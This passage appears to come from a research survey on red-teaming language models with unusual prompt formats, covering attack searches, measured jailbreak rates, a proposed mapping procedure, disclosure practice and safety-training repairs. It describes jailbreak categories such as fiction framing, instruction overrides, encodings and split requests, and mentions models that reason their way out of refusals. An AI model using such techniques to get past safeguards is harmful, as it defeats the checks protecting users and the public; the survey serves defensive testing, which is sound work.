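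The search begins with 100 requests. At each of 15,000 steps, the algorithm picks a filled cell at random, varies the request stored there and sends the new version to the model under test. It keeps the new request if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the request already there. The algorithm can therefore keep a mediocre result in an unexplored part of the grid, which an ordinary search for the strongest attack would discard.

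In the table, a cell counts as vulnerable if its score is above 0.5.

| Model | Cells filled | Vulnerable cells | Average score of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 0.47 |

The maps show where each model is vulnerable, which a single success rate cannot show. Llama is vulnerable in almost every cell the search reached, while GPT-OSS-20B's vulnerable cells are mixed with safe ones. By comparison, randomly generated requests filled only 5% of Llama's grid and less than 1% of GPT-OSS-20B's.

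An empty cell means only that the search found nothing to put there, and the model may still be unsafe. An attack method that keeps refining one request filled 63% of GPT-OSS-20B's grid, compared with 36% for MAP-Elites, but it found only 73 vulnerable cells, half as many as MAP-Elites. Results also vary by chance. In three shorter searches of 3,000 queries each, the share of cells filled for Llama 4 Maverick averaged 24%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A red team that relied on one short run could miss much of what another run would find.

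GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.50, which Munshi and colleagues attribute to much stronger safety training. The limit may be exactly 0.50 because the score gives equal weight to the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their probability ratings. If neither judge ever voted "unsafe", no reply could score above 0.50. That would still be a good result for GPT-5-Mini, but an average of 0.47 would not mean that its typical reply was moderately harmful.

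Neither axis describes the format of a prompt, so a model with no vulnerable cells on this grid could still fail in base64. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that using two axes loses information. For unusual formats, one axis might be how much of the ordinary spelling survives, from all of it in plain text to none in base64. A program could often calculate this. Another might be how rare the format is in a public pretraining collection such as Olmo 3's. A nested table keeps the spelling but scatters a sentence across cells, so a third axis could measure how far apart neighbouring words are placed.

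To find hidden skills, the search could also be changed to store, in each cell, the format that the model reads best. It would use only harmless sentences and leave refusals for a later test. But somebody still has to choose the axes. If a format differs from plain text in a way that no axis measures, it would land in the same cell as plain text, and the search would probably discard it for something easier to read.

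### Red teams that lose their variety

Many automated red teams use reinforcement learning. An attacking model writes requests, and training rewards it when one succeeds. The attacker gets better at succeeding, but training doesn't reward it for continuing to try different approaches.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this effect. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a smaller model trained to resist the attacks as they improved. Each of three runs updated the attacker 24 times and the defender 12 times.

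To measure variety, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals. A program converted each attack into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and d_b is the average distance between pairs of attacks on goal b. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) after u updates is

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where the sums run over the goals and d_b(0) is the distance before training. An ADR of 1 means that the attacker has kept all its original variety.

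At the final checks, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, a loss of 37% to 39%. Over the same period, the attacker's first attempt went from succeeding against the original defender on 4% of goals or fewer to succeeding on between 58% and 85%. A developer watching only the success rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the fall in ADR.

In two of the runs, ADR at first rose well above 1, reaching 1.66 in one, and did not fall below 0.75 until after 10 to 12 updates. Part of the later decline occurred because the attacks grew longer, and long texts tend to lie closer together on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, ADR was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which is still a loss of about 30%.

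The kinds of attack that succeeded also changed. An automatic classifier assigned each successful attack to the closest of seven descriptions, and the table shows four of these categories as shares of all successful attacks in the three runs.

| Kind of attack | Before training | First three updates | Last three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the request as fiction or a hypothetical | 0% | 14.4% | 63.2% |
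| Asks for the answer in another form | 65% | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Tries to override earlier instructions | 30% | 16.8% | 7.7% |
| Disguises or encodes the request | 5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Number of successful attacks | 20 | 541 | 5,616 |

Disguised requests, the last kind, come closest to unusual formats, but they also include euphemisms, misspellings and requests split into pieces. The second kind mostly concerns the form of the answer, such as a list or code, not how the request is written. The 5% before training was one attack out of 20, so disguised requests were rare from the start. Total successes rose tenfold between the early and late updates, so a falling share does not always mean fewer successful attacks. For example, successful requests for another form of answer rose from roughly 290 to 880 even though their share fell.

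Even so, an attacker that uses an encoding in about one in a thousand of its successful attacks is a poor way to test encodings. Encoded attacks probably earned few rewards because Phi-4-mini reads encodings badly, though Tava did not test this explanation. If so, training would steer the attacker away from formats that the current defender can't read, and the attacker would no longer try them against a later defender that can.

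Tava points out the experiment's limits. The decision to stop came after the results were seen, which makes the statistics somewhat too favourable, and all three runs were measured on the same goals. The experiment included no comparison with a fixed defender, so the cause of the narrowing is uncertain, though earlier work had reported a similar loss under this kind of training. Researchers have also built red teams that reward an attack for being new or for differing from past attempts, and such a reward seems close to essential for finding unlisted formats.

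### Blind spots and unreadable formats

These searches depend on language models to invent tasks or judge answers, and those models may share the subject's weaknesses. If GPT-4o is both scientist and subject, a format that it can read but never proposes will stay untested. It helps to use another developer's model as the scientist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, proposed different tasks. But the leading models were trained on much of the same web text and may overlook the same things. Afkanpour and colleagues propose using a panel of models and weighting their judgments by how reliable each model seems. That should reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes, but it won't help with a format that none of them proposes.

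A scientist model can propose a format that it cannot read. In Lu and colleagues' system, the tasks are programs, so a scientist could write a few lines of code that encode any sentence in base64 and check the subject's translation against the original. This works for encodings, ciphers and nested data, where the rules are exact, but not for Arabizi. A scientist that knows little Arabizi might write sentences that no Arabic speaker would recognize.

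The filters can also discard what a red team is looking for. GPT-4o might reasonably reject a second way of replacing letters as not "interestingly new", though a model's refusals may differ greatly between the two. In mathematics, Afkanpour and colleagues checked 180 questions by hand and found that the automatic check had caught 7 of the 8 faulty ones but also rejected 14 of the 172 good ones. Losing 8% of ordinary questions does little harm, but the loss would be more serious if the rejected questions were mostly the strange ones.

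Weak attempts by the subject also hide skills. If a subject must succeed in at least three of five attempts to pass, a model that reads a format correctly 20% of the time would fail the test 94% of the time. A search for hidden skills should record even one success if guessing is unlikely to produce it.

The search can also fail because of its judge. A reading test on harmless text needs no judge, because a program can check the answers. Measuring refusals is harder, because the subject may reply in the same format as the request. A program can decode a base64 reply before the judge sees it, but a reply in Igbo or Arabizi needs a judge that can read the language, which often means a person. If the judge can't read the reply, it may score a harmful answer as harmless, and the search will mark that format as safe. Researchers should therefore give the judge the same reading test as the subject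 before using its scores.

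## A procedure for mapping untrained skills

Testers have separate methods for finding formats, for measuring how well a model reads them, and for checking whether its refusals still depend on whether a request is harmful. They seldom combine these methods, so most of what is known about a model comes from the formats somebody happened to try. *RACC* (2026) similarly criticizes safety testing in general for relying on fixed collections of prompts with no principled way to judge how complete they are.

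The procedure below combines published parts into a map of one model. It is a proposal, and it remains untested as a whole.

1. List formats by family, such as encodings, changes of script, character drawings and layouts.
2. Measure how well the model reads each format, using only harmless text.
3. For every format it can read, send matched harmful and harmless requests in plain text, in the template alone, and in the format.
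4. Classify each reply by whether the model understood the request and whether it refused.
5. Rank the gaps by how usable the harmful answers are.
6. Keep a few whole families out of safety training, and use them to test whether the training carries over.
7. Repeat the process for each new model.

### From a list to a ranking

Formats that take similar skills to read, such as ciphers that replace letters, belong to the same family. If a format has exact rules, a program should convert the text. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) checked 150 harmful prompts after altering them in controlled ways and found that 134 had kept their harmful intent. A helpful answer to one of the other 16 would look like a safety failure even though it wasn't one. For formats without exact rules, such as Arabizi, a fluent reader should check the converted text.

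Running the reading test before any harmful request saves work and prevents misinterpretation of the results. The pass mark should be fairly low, perhaps half of the sentences, since a model that reads a format unreliably may still give a harmful answer on a second or third try. Formats that fail stay on the list for testing on the next model.

Sending harmless requests as well takes little extra effort. Zhang and colleagues point out that one published benchmark already applied the same ten ciphers to harmless text to score decoding and to harmful text to score attacks. Its developers needed only to count refusals of the harmless text to get a harm gap. Zhang and colleagues also found twelve faults in measurements of this kind, six of which make a model look safer than it is.

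When classifying replies, testers should record what stopped each request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three layers: a classifier that screens the request, the model's own refusal, and a filter on the finished answer. The provider's classifier stopped 18.6% of one set of harmful prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and 4.0% of the matching harmless ones. A tester who discarded these blocked requests as errors would lose almost a fifth of the harmful set. The layers also need different repairs, because a classifier that can't read base64 has a different problem from a model that can read it but doesn't refuse.

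The table gives invented results for an imaginary model, with 100 requests or sentences behind each figure.

| Format | Sentences read | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap | Usable harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 100 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 1 |
| An encoding | 96 | 93 | 88 | 5 | 0 |
| A romanized script | 91 | 60 | 6 | 54 | 22 |
| A nested table | 98 | 70 | 4 | 66 | 6 |
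| A character drawing | 20 | not tested | not tested | – | – |

The romanized script should come first because it produced 22 usable answers, compared with 1 in plain text. The encoding has by far the smallest harm gap, so ranking by that gap alone would have led developers to fix the encoding first, even though it produced no harmful answers.

Usable answers also differ in how much damage they could do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates jailbreaks on four scales: how far a technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. These scales come from a draft framework for cyberattacks, but they suit formats too. A gap matters more if it appears in many areas of harm, and if a free website can convert text into the format.

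### Families kept in reserve, and new models

If a developer trains a model on examples in every listed format, good results on the list no longer show how the model would handle a format outside it. The developer should therefore leave whole families of related formats out of training, not just single formats. Base64, for example, has close relatives, and training on one may help with the others without helping with anything else.

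OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related precaution. In each fixed jailbreak test, half of the prompts came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had not used to make training data. This is a good test of whether training carries over to a new attacker, but it may not test new formats, since two attackers can use the same ones.

A reserve is hard to maintain. If a test finds a serious gap in a reserved family, the developer has to repair it, probably using examples from that family. The family is then no longer a fair test, and the developer needs another. It makes sense to reserve several families from the start and test only one or two on each model.

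A map goes out of date with the next release, because a new model may read formats that the old one couldn't and may also be less robust in general. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran two kinds of automated attack on three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful goals. The attacks succeeded in 5.76% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. Part of the rise may have occurred because Franco had to replace the attacking model between rounds. Franco tested encodings only on the two older models, so the study doesn't show whether their good results carried over to Fable 5.1.

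### What the map would cost

Suppose a red team lists forty formats. For each format, it sends 100 requests in each of the six combinations of harmful or harmless content with plain text, template or encoded text. That takes 40 × 6 × 100 = 24,000 queries. The plain-text requests are the same for every format, so sending them only once reduces the total to 200 + 40 × 400 = 16,200.

The reading test saves more queries. With 100 harmless sentences for each of the forty formats, it takes 4,000 queries. If the model can read 25 of the formats, the refusal tests take another 200 + 25 × 400 = 10,200, for a total of 14,200. Franco sent 46,956 prompts with fixed disguises to each of two models, so an outside tester could easily map single formats.

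Testing pairs of formats takes far more queries than testing single formats. Order matters, since putting base64 text inside a nested table gives a different input from encoding the whole table in base64. Forty formats therefore make 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs, which at 600 queries each require 936,000 queries.

### Borrowing from software testing

Software testers have long had the same problem of too many combinations to test. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a word processor with ten on-off text settings, such as bold and underline. Testing every combination would take 1,024 tests. But most software failures depend on only a few settings, so it may be enough to test every on-off combination of any three settings at least once, which takes 13 tests.

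The table of those 13 tests is a covering array. Each row is a test and each column is a setting, and any t columns together contain every possible combination of their values. For n settings with v values each, the number of rows grows roughly as

vᵗ log n

Adding values therefore increases the number of rows much more than adding settings does. A pair of formats amounts to two settings with forty values each. An array that covers all pairs of those values needs 1,600 rows, so on its own it requires as many tests as trying every pair.

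The array needs fewer tests because it doesn't try every pair of formats with every request. It has four settings: the inner format, the outer format, the combination of content and presentation, and the request. Every value of each setting must appear with every value of each other setting in at least one row. Pairing 100 requests with 40 formats gives 4,000 combinations, so the array needs at least 4,000 rows, and a suitable arrangement needs no more. That is less than half a percent of 936,000.

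These 4,000 queries include each pair of formats only two or three times. If the six combinations of content and presentation appear equally often, about 667 queries carry a harmful request in the double format, so more than half of the 1,560 pairs never get one. A covering array works well for a program that crashes every time two settings are combined, but a model that answers harmfully 20% of the time needs repeated tests. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) describes arrays in which every combination appears at least λ times, and recommends them for systems that behave unpredictably.

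A better plan for formats is to send ten harmful requests in each pair, then run all six combinations only on pairs that produce a harmful answer. With all forty formats, the first stage takes 15,600 queries. If the red team uses only the 25 formats that the model can read, it has 600 pairs to test and needs 6,000 queries. A pair that produces harmful answers 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one in ten tries, but a pair with a 5% rate has a 60% chance of producing none.

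Even a complete test of pairs misses failures that need three or more conditions. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing pairs can miss 10% to 40% of software bugs, or more. In one NASA database, 67% of the failures needed only a single value, and testing all pairs would have caught 93%. Language models may not follow the same pattern, because they are not collections of separate rules.

The closest evidence is from older models. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) took 12 ways to rewrite a prompt, applied all 132 ordered pairs of them to 520 harmful prompts, and tested the results on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model. Most pairs worked no better than the stronger of their two rewrites alone. A few worked better, but they differed from model to model. This suggests that testing each rewrite alone would find most of the danger, but that a tester can't predict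 which pairs will be more effective than their parts.

Their comparison of paired and single changes may be skewed because they calculated each pair's success only on prompts where both changes had survived, but used all 520 prompts for the single changes. The surviving prompts may have been easier or harder than the rest. They also used a language model to rewrite the prompts, and it often undid one change while making the next, which wouldn't happen if a program did the rewriting.

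### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 100 requests in some format. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. For a 95% upper limit on p after n clean trials, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper limit p is close to 3/n after n clean trials. After 100 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Ten clean trials, as in the test of pairs, leave a limit of 26%, though 3/n gives too high a figure for so few trials.

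In one of the outside tests in Anthropic's card, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 questions with both good and bad uses. The attacker got useful information from Fable 5.1 for two of the mixed questions and none of the harmful ones. That is a strong result, but under the rule it is compatible with success on up to 3% of similar harmful questions.

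A 3% success rate is not negligible when attackers can keep trying. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To account for this, OpenAI's card reports how often the model withstands all n attempts, for different values of n, in tests with attackers that adapt over several turns.

The rule also doesn't account for testing many formats. If forty formats each had a true rate of 3%, about two of them would probably look clean after 100 trials. Pooling 100 clean trials from each of forty formats gives 4,000 clean trials and an upper limit of 0.075%, but that limit applies to the average across formats, so one format could still have a rate of nearly 3%.

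All these limits hold only if the test requests resemble those attackers would send. The harm gap is even less certain because it is the difference between two measured rates. A red team should therefore repeat the test with more requests before acting on a moderate change.

### What counts as coverage

Coverage can mean the share of a defined list that somebody has tested. Two papers on automated attacks use the word differently. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of harm policies and languages. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a published taxonomy of ways to write prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page, e-mail or other text that an agent reads.

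| Measure | Units | A unit counts when | Score if every attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share tested | Formats on a list | Somebody has tested it | 100% |
| Hu and colleagues | 14 policies × 8 languages | More than 1,000 of 10,000 attempts are distinct successes | 0% |
| Damianakis and Psounis | 6 classes, 34 techniques, 132 sub-techniques | At least one attempt succeeds | 0% |

The measures based on successes are useful for comparing attackers on the same model but poor for testing safety, because a low score could mean that the model is safe or that the attacker was weak. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their own measure. A map should therefore report the share of formats tested, the share the model could read, and the share that produced at least one usable harmful answer.

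The threshold also matters. A format with a 2% rate of harmful answers would have an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but it would not count under Hu and colleagues' rule. If the rule required only one success, almost any model would fail given enough attempts. At a rate of 0.1%, 100 attempts would usually find nothing and 10,000 would almost certainly find something, so a coverage figure means little without the number of attempts.

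Damianakis and Psounis give a good reason to report coverage alongside success rates. In a system they cite, a search that reused earlier successful attacks worked more often than one that explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the exploring search found 81. They also cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but an attacker restricted to one technique in only 36%. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

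Testers can also apply the idea to tests they have already run. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe how to calculate the share of all pairs or triples of settings that a set of tests includes, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose. *RACC* proposes measuring coverage by the model's internal representations instead of a list. This might show that a new format produces activity unlike any in earlier tests, even if the format belongs to no listed family.

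### What developers and evaluators report

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 comes close to the proposed procedure in one respect, since it reports tests of both harmful and harmless requests across the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model avoided giving harmful help on 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On the Claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, it avoided giving harmful help on 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. The low refusal rates on harmless requests show that the model did not get these results by refusing everything.

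The languages are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and the main results combine them. None is as rare as Igbo or Amharic, where earlier studies found the largest problems. None of the card's section headings mentions encodings, unusual scripts or layouts. If all the requests are in ordinary text and cover every policy area in every language, they fill all 112 combinations of area and language. If forty unusual formats were counted alongside ordinary text, the same requests would fill 2.4% of the combinations of area, language and format.

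Anthropic also uses an automated attacker that can send the model up to 400 messages, go back after a failure and try something new. The attacker may well try encodings, but Anthropic does not break down the results by format, even though format can matter. Anthropic reports that its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, are still vulnerable to harmful requests split up and scattered through longer structured text and to answers in disguised form.

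OpenAI's card covers harmful requests that combine text with images, one unusual format, as well as refusals of legitimate requests. It divides its fixed jailbreak tests by type of harm (biology, violence and cybersecurity). In a separate account of the model's development, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An overall rate like this could rise even if refusals in one format did not improve.

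Franco's study has the best recent evidence on encodings in leading models. It tested base64, character ciphers and four other fixed ways of disguising or framing a request. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated the answer harmful. Opus 4.8 gave 80 confirmed harmful answers (0.17%) and Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04%).

These percentages pool all six methods, but the counts still limit how high the rate for any single method could be. Each method accounts for 7,826 of the attempts, so even if all 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 had come from base64, its rate there would be only 1.0%. The same calculation for Fable 5 gives 0.2%. Both models seem to give very little harmful help in well-known encodings. Since the counts cover only harmful requests, they don't show whether the models judged the content or refused everything encoded. They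 also provide little evidence about formats that rarely appear in published attacks.

Other outside evaluators also choose breadth over exhaustive testing. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models, with separate scores for standard tests, jailbreaks, languages and compliance with rules. Outsiders can't check everything that developers report. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* found 56 safety claims in selected parts of two system cards, but only 29 could be tested by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or the developer's own evaluation process. Outsiders can test claims about whether a model refuses harmful requests in a given format.

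### Formats that no list contains

No list of formats will be complete, and a map can't show that a model is safe in formats outside it. It can still replace a vague assurance with a dated list that other people can extend. Automated searches can suggest new entries, and results on the reserved families give a rough estimate of how the model handles formats its training left out. That estimate may be too optimistic, because formats nobody thought to list could differ from the listed ones in important ways.

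Codes that a user invents and explains in the prompt are a harder case. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet, so nobody can test every letter-substitution cipher. A red team can instead treat these ciphers as one family and draw a new one at random for each request. If 100 requests in 100 random ciphers produce no harmful answers, the 3% limit applies to the average over the whole family, however large it is. Some individual ciphers could still be much worse, and the limit doesn't apply to codes built on a different principle.

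A more serious problem with using families is that one format can be a poor guide to another. Lookalike letters and bold mathematical letters seem to belong to the same family, yet Llama-3.1-8B's refusals in the two were very different. The procedure therefore tests every readable format and uses families only to organize the list and choose what to reserve. A red team can check whether its families are useful by comparing how much harm gaps vary within and between them. If the gaps vary as much within families as between them, reserving a whole family is no better than reserving the same number of formats at random.

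### Who should see the map

A complete map would tell attackers which formats to use, and even a single technique can have serious consequences. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and that a new classifier now blocks that jailbreak in more than 99% of cases.

Keeping the map secret also has limits, because a determined attacker can find some weaknesses without it. When Franco's automated attackers succeeded, they usually needed only one or two rounds of refinement and no human expert. A map would help an attacker most with rare formats that such a search seldom tries, whose weaknesses developers are also least likely to have fixed.

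A red team could publish its method, its list of families, the number of trials and the share of formats tested, and privately send the developer the rows with usable harmful answers. Once the developer has fixed the problem, the team could describe those rows publicly in general terms. This compromise follows existing practice. Bugnot and colleagues reported their findings to the developers before publication and withheld the details needed to carry out the attacks. Anthropic runs a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can privately submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

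Reading scores also need some care, even though they look harmless, because a table showing that a model can read a format its content guard cannot would show attackers where the gap is. Developers could share such results with a government testing body first, so that someone outside the company can check the map before the public sees it.

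## Which repairs carry over to new formats

Developers can often close a safety gap in one format by training on that format, as the past-tense experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested. Nobody can list every format, so a repair is more valuable if it also helps in formats that the training left out. To check this, developers have to keep some formats or languages out of training and then test the model on them. They also have to include harmless requests in the test, to rule out the possibility that the model is refusing everything.

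### Ordinary post-training

General post-training might improve refusals in all formats, even without training on unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues examined this with Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each of three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. All three copies come from the same base model. The table gives refusal rates in percent and gaps in percentage points, for plain text and for lookalike letters.

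| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text: harmful refused | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Plain text: harmless refused | 45 | 17 | 16 |
| Plain text: harm gap | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Lookalike letters: harmful refused | 99 | 90 | 94 |
| Lookalike letters: harmless refused | 79 | 61 | 48 |
| Lookalike letters: harm gap | 20 | 29 | 46 |
| Difference between the two gaps | 35 | 50 | 34 |

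From the first stage to the last, the harm gap grew by 25 points in plain text and by 26 points in lookalike letters. The 95% interval for the second increase is 14 to 38 points, so the improvement is probably real. Post-training helped about as much in lookalike letters as in plain text, so the encoding ended about as far behind as it started.

The gains came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. Tülu 3's training data included harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, to reduce needless refusals, and the benefit seems to have carried over to the encoding. Refusals of harmful requests fell slightly in both formats. The experiment is therefore encouraging for models that refuse too much, but it covers only one training recipe and provides little evidence on whether ordinary post-training would help a model that answers harmful requests in an unusual format. The gap also grew in two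 other encodings, but those figures are unreliable because too many replies just copied the request.

### Training on more languages

The obvious next step is to add more formats to safety training. Yoosuf and colleagues found that refusals learned in one structured syntax don't necessarily carry over to another, so the question is how to train on a few formats so that the rest also improve. The most detailed recent evidence comes from languages.

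*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The student receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example, while the teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's. If it works, the model will respond to the Bengali text alone as it did with the English included. Nobody has to write example answers in any language. The team estimates that writing them would have cost $650 for supervised fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference tuning.

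A few tokens, such as the first words of a refusal, largely decide whether an answer is safe. The method therefore gives each token a weight

w = (1 − H / log K) × (1 − p)

where H is the teacher's uncertainty (its entropy) over its K = 32 likeliest tokens, and p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's first choice. If the teacher is almost certain to begin a refusal and the student gives that word a probability of 10%, the weight is close to 0.9. If the student already gives it 95%, the weight is at most 0.05, and training mostly leaves that token alone.

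Training used requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and testing covered ten languages. The table shows the percentage of MultiJail prompts that drew an unsafe or unusable answer. Of the four languages in the table, only Bengali was in the training data. The self-distillation rows are for the version in which the student writes the training answers.

| Model and training | Bengali | Thai | Swahili | Javanese |
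|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no extra training | 14.0 | 10.8 | 69.5 | 39.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.6 | 0.6 | 50.8 | 6.4 |
| Self-distillation | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 22.2 | 9.5 | 94.9 | 19.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 2.5 | 96.2 | 35.9 |
| Self-distillation | 3.8 | 1.9 | 67.6 | 16.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning was a narrow repair for Qwen3-8B. It more than halved failures in Bengali, but had no effect on them in Swahili and made them much more common in Javanese. Self-distillation carried over far better in Llama, where failures in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1%.

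Qwen's high remaining failure rate in Swahili is mostly a problem of language ability, which more safety training is unlikely to fix. In a second version of the method, where the teacher writes the training answers, 63.8% of the prompts still failed, 57.1% because the answers were unusable and only 6.7% because they were unsafe. Qin and colleagues found that the model reasoned safely in English but then could not write a proper answer in Swahili.

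The teacher's input makes a large difference. When the researchers gave it ready-made refusals instead of the English request and the instruction to reason, Llama's failure rate across the ten languages was 11.6% instead of 2.0%. Its score on a multilingual knowledge test also fell from 48% to 19%. The researchers suspect that the model learned a shortcut from the ready-made refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, and the models became less safe.

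Self-distillation requires good translations and a model that already refuses reliably in English. Because the training requests were all harmful, the model may also have started refusing harmless requests in Swahili. The checks of general ability would not show this, since they used knowledge and mathematics questions.

Qin and colleagues tested only languages. The method would be easy to try on encodings, because a program can encode any plain-text request perfectly. But a model pretrained on a lot of Javanese may have learned links between Javanese and English that it lacks for a cipher, so success with unseen languages is only moderate evidence about unseen encodings.

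### Teaching a model the rules

Most safety training shows a model which requests to refuse and leaves it to infer the rule. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a four-step method that teaches the model the rules themselves. The company used this method for its o-series reasoning models.

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Give the model safety-related prompts along with the text of the relevant safety rules, and collect its reasoning and answers. A second model that can see the rules discards poor examples.
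3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains. It now has to recall the rules and reason about them without seeing them.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model that can see the rules scores the answers.

A repair based on written rules should carry over to new formats, because a written rule concerns what a request asks for, whatever the request looks like. If the model restates an encoded request in plain words while reasoning, the rule applies as it would to any other request.

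In OpenAI's main example, a user asks o1 in ROT13 for help avoiding the police and tells it to answer without printing the decoded text. In its private reasoning, the model decodes the request, identifies the encoding as probably an attempt to get around the rules, and considers which rule applies. It then refuses. One chosen example can't show how often this works. OpenAI says the method generalizes strongly to safety situations outside the training data, but the announcement gives no figures for encodings or languages. It does report that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests, so the gain did not come from refusing more requests of every kind.

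In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied why training on plain refusals generalizes badly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests paired with short refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful examples. The model then reliably refused direct harmful requests, even with only 800 refusal examples, but often failed against four kinds of attack that were not in the training data. When the researchers counted an attack as successful only if none of 128 sampled answers was safe, the success rate fell by 60% on average. They conclude that the model has the knowledge it needs to refuse, but the training doesn't get it to use that knowledge consistently.

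That test is easy to pass. A model that refuses only 2% of the time has a 92% chance of refusing at least once in 128 attempts. The result shows that the model could refuse, but not that it nearly always recognized the harm.

To explain the failures, they borrow a bound from the theory of how a classifier transfers to new data:

test error ≤ training error + d(training, test) + λ

Here d measures how differently the model represents the two sets of inputs, and λ is an error that training can't remove. Adding more refusal examples of the same kind reduces the first term but not necessarily the second. In a plot of the model's activations, direct harmful requests formed a separate group, while the unfamiliar attacks were mixed in with harmless requests.

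Their repair resembles deliberative alignment. Another model writes reasoning that follows a set of guidelines, two judge models check the reasoning and the refusal, and the model being trained learns from the result without seeing the guidelines. They report a significant improvement against unfamiliar attacks, but these attacks mostly change only wording or framing. One has "cipher" in its name but uses ordinary language, so the improvement doesn't show that the repair works against real encodings.

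Models may need surprisingly few examples of safety reasoning. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied models that, after training on harmless reasoning tasks, reason their way out of refusing harmful requests. Adding as few as 50 such examples reduced the attack success rate to a low level without hurting the model's other reasoning. But its reasoning still sometimes included arguments for complying.

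### What remains after training on rules

Training a model on safety rules does not erase its earlier behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used reasoning from stronger models to train six smaller ones on safety rules, then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. Many prompts that drew an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time. The models had learned to refuse these prompts, but did so unreliably.

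The researchers suspected that the unsafe answers came from habits that the models already had before this training. They ran each answer through the model as it was before and after training, and compared the activations at the last token using the cosine similarity

a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction. Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity, meaning that the trained model was treating them much as the old one had. Choosing the least similar of eight answers cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. It helped by a similar amount or more after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

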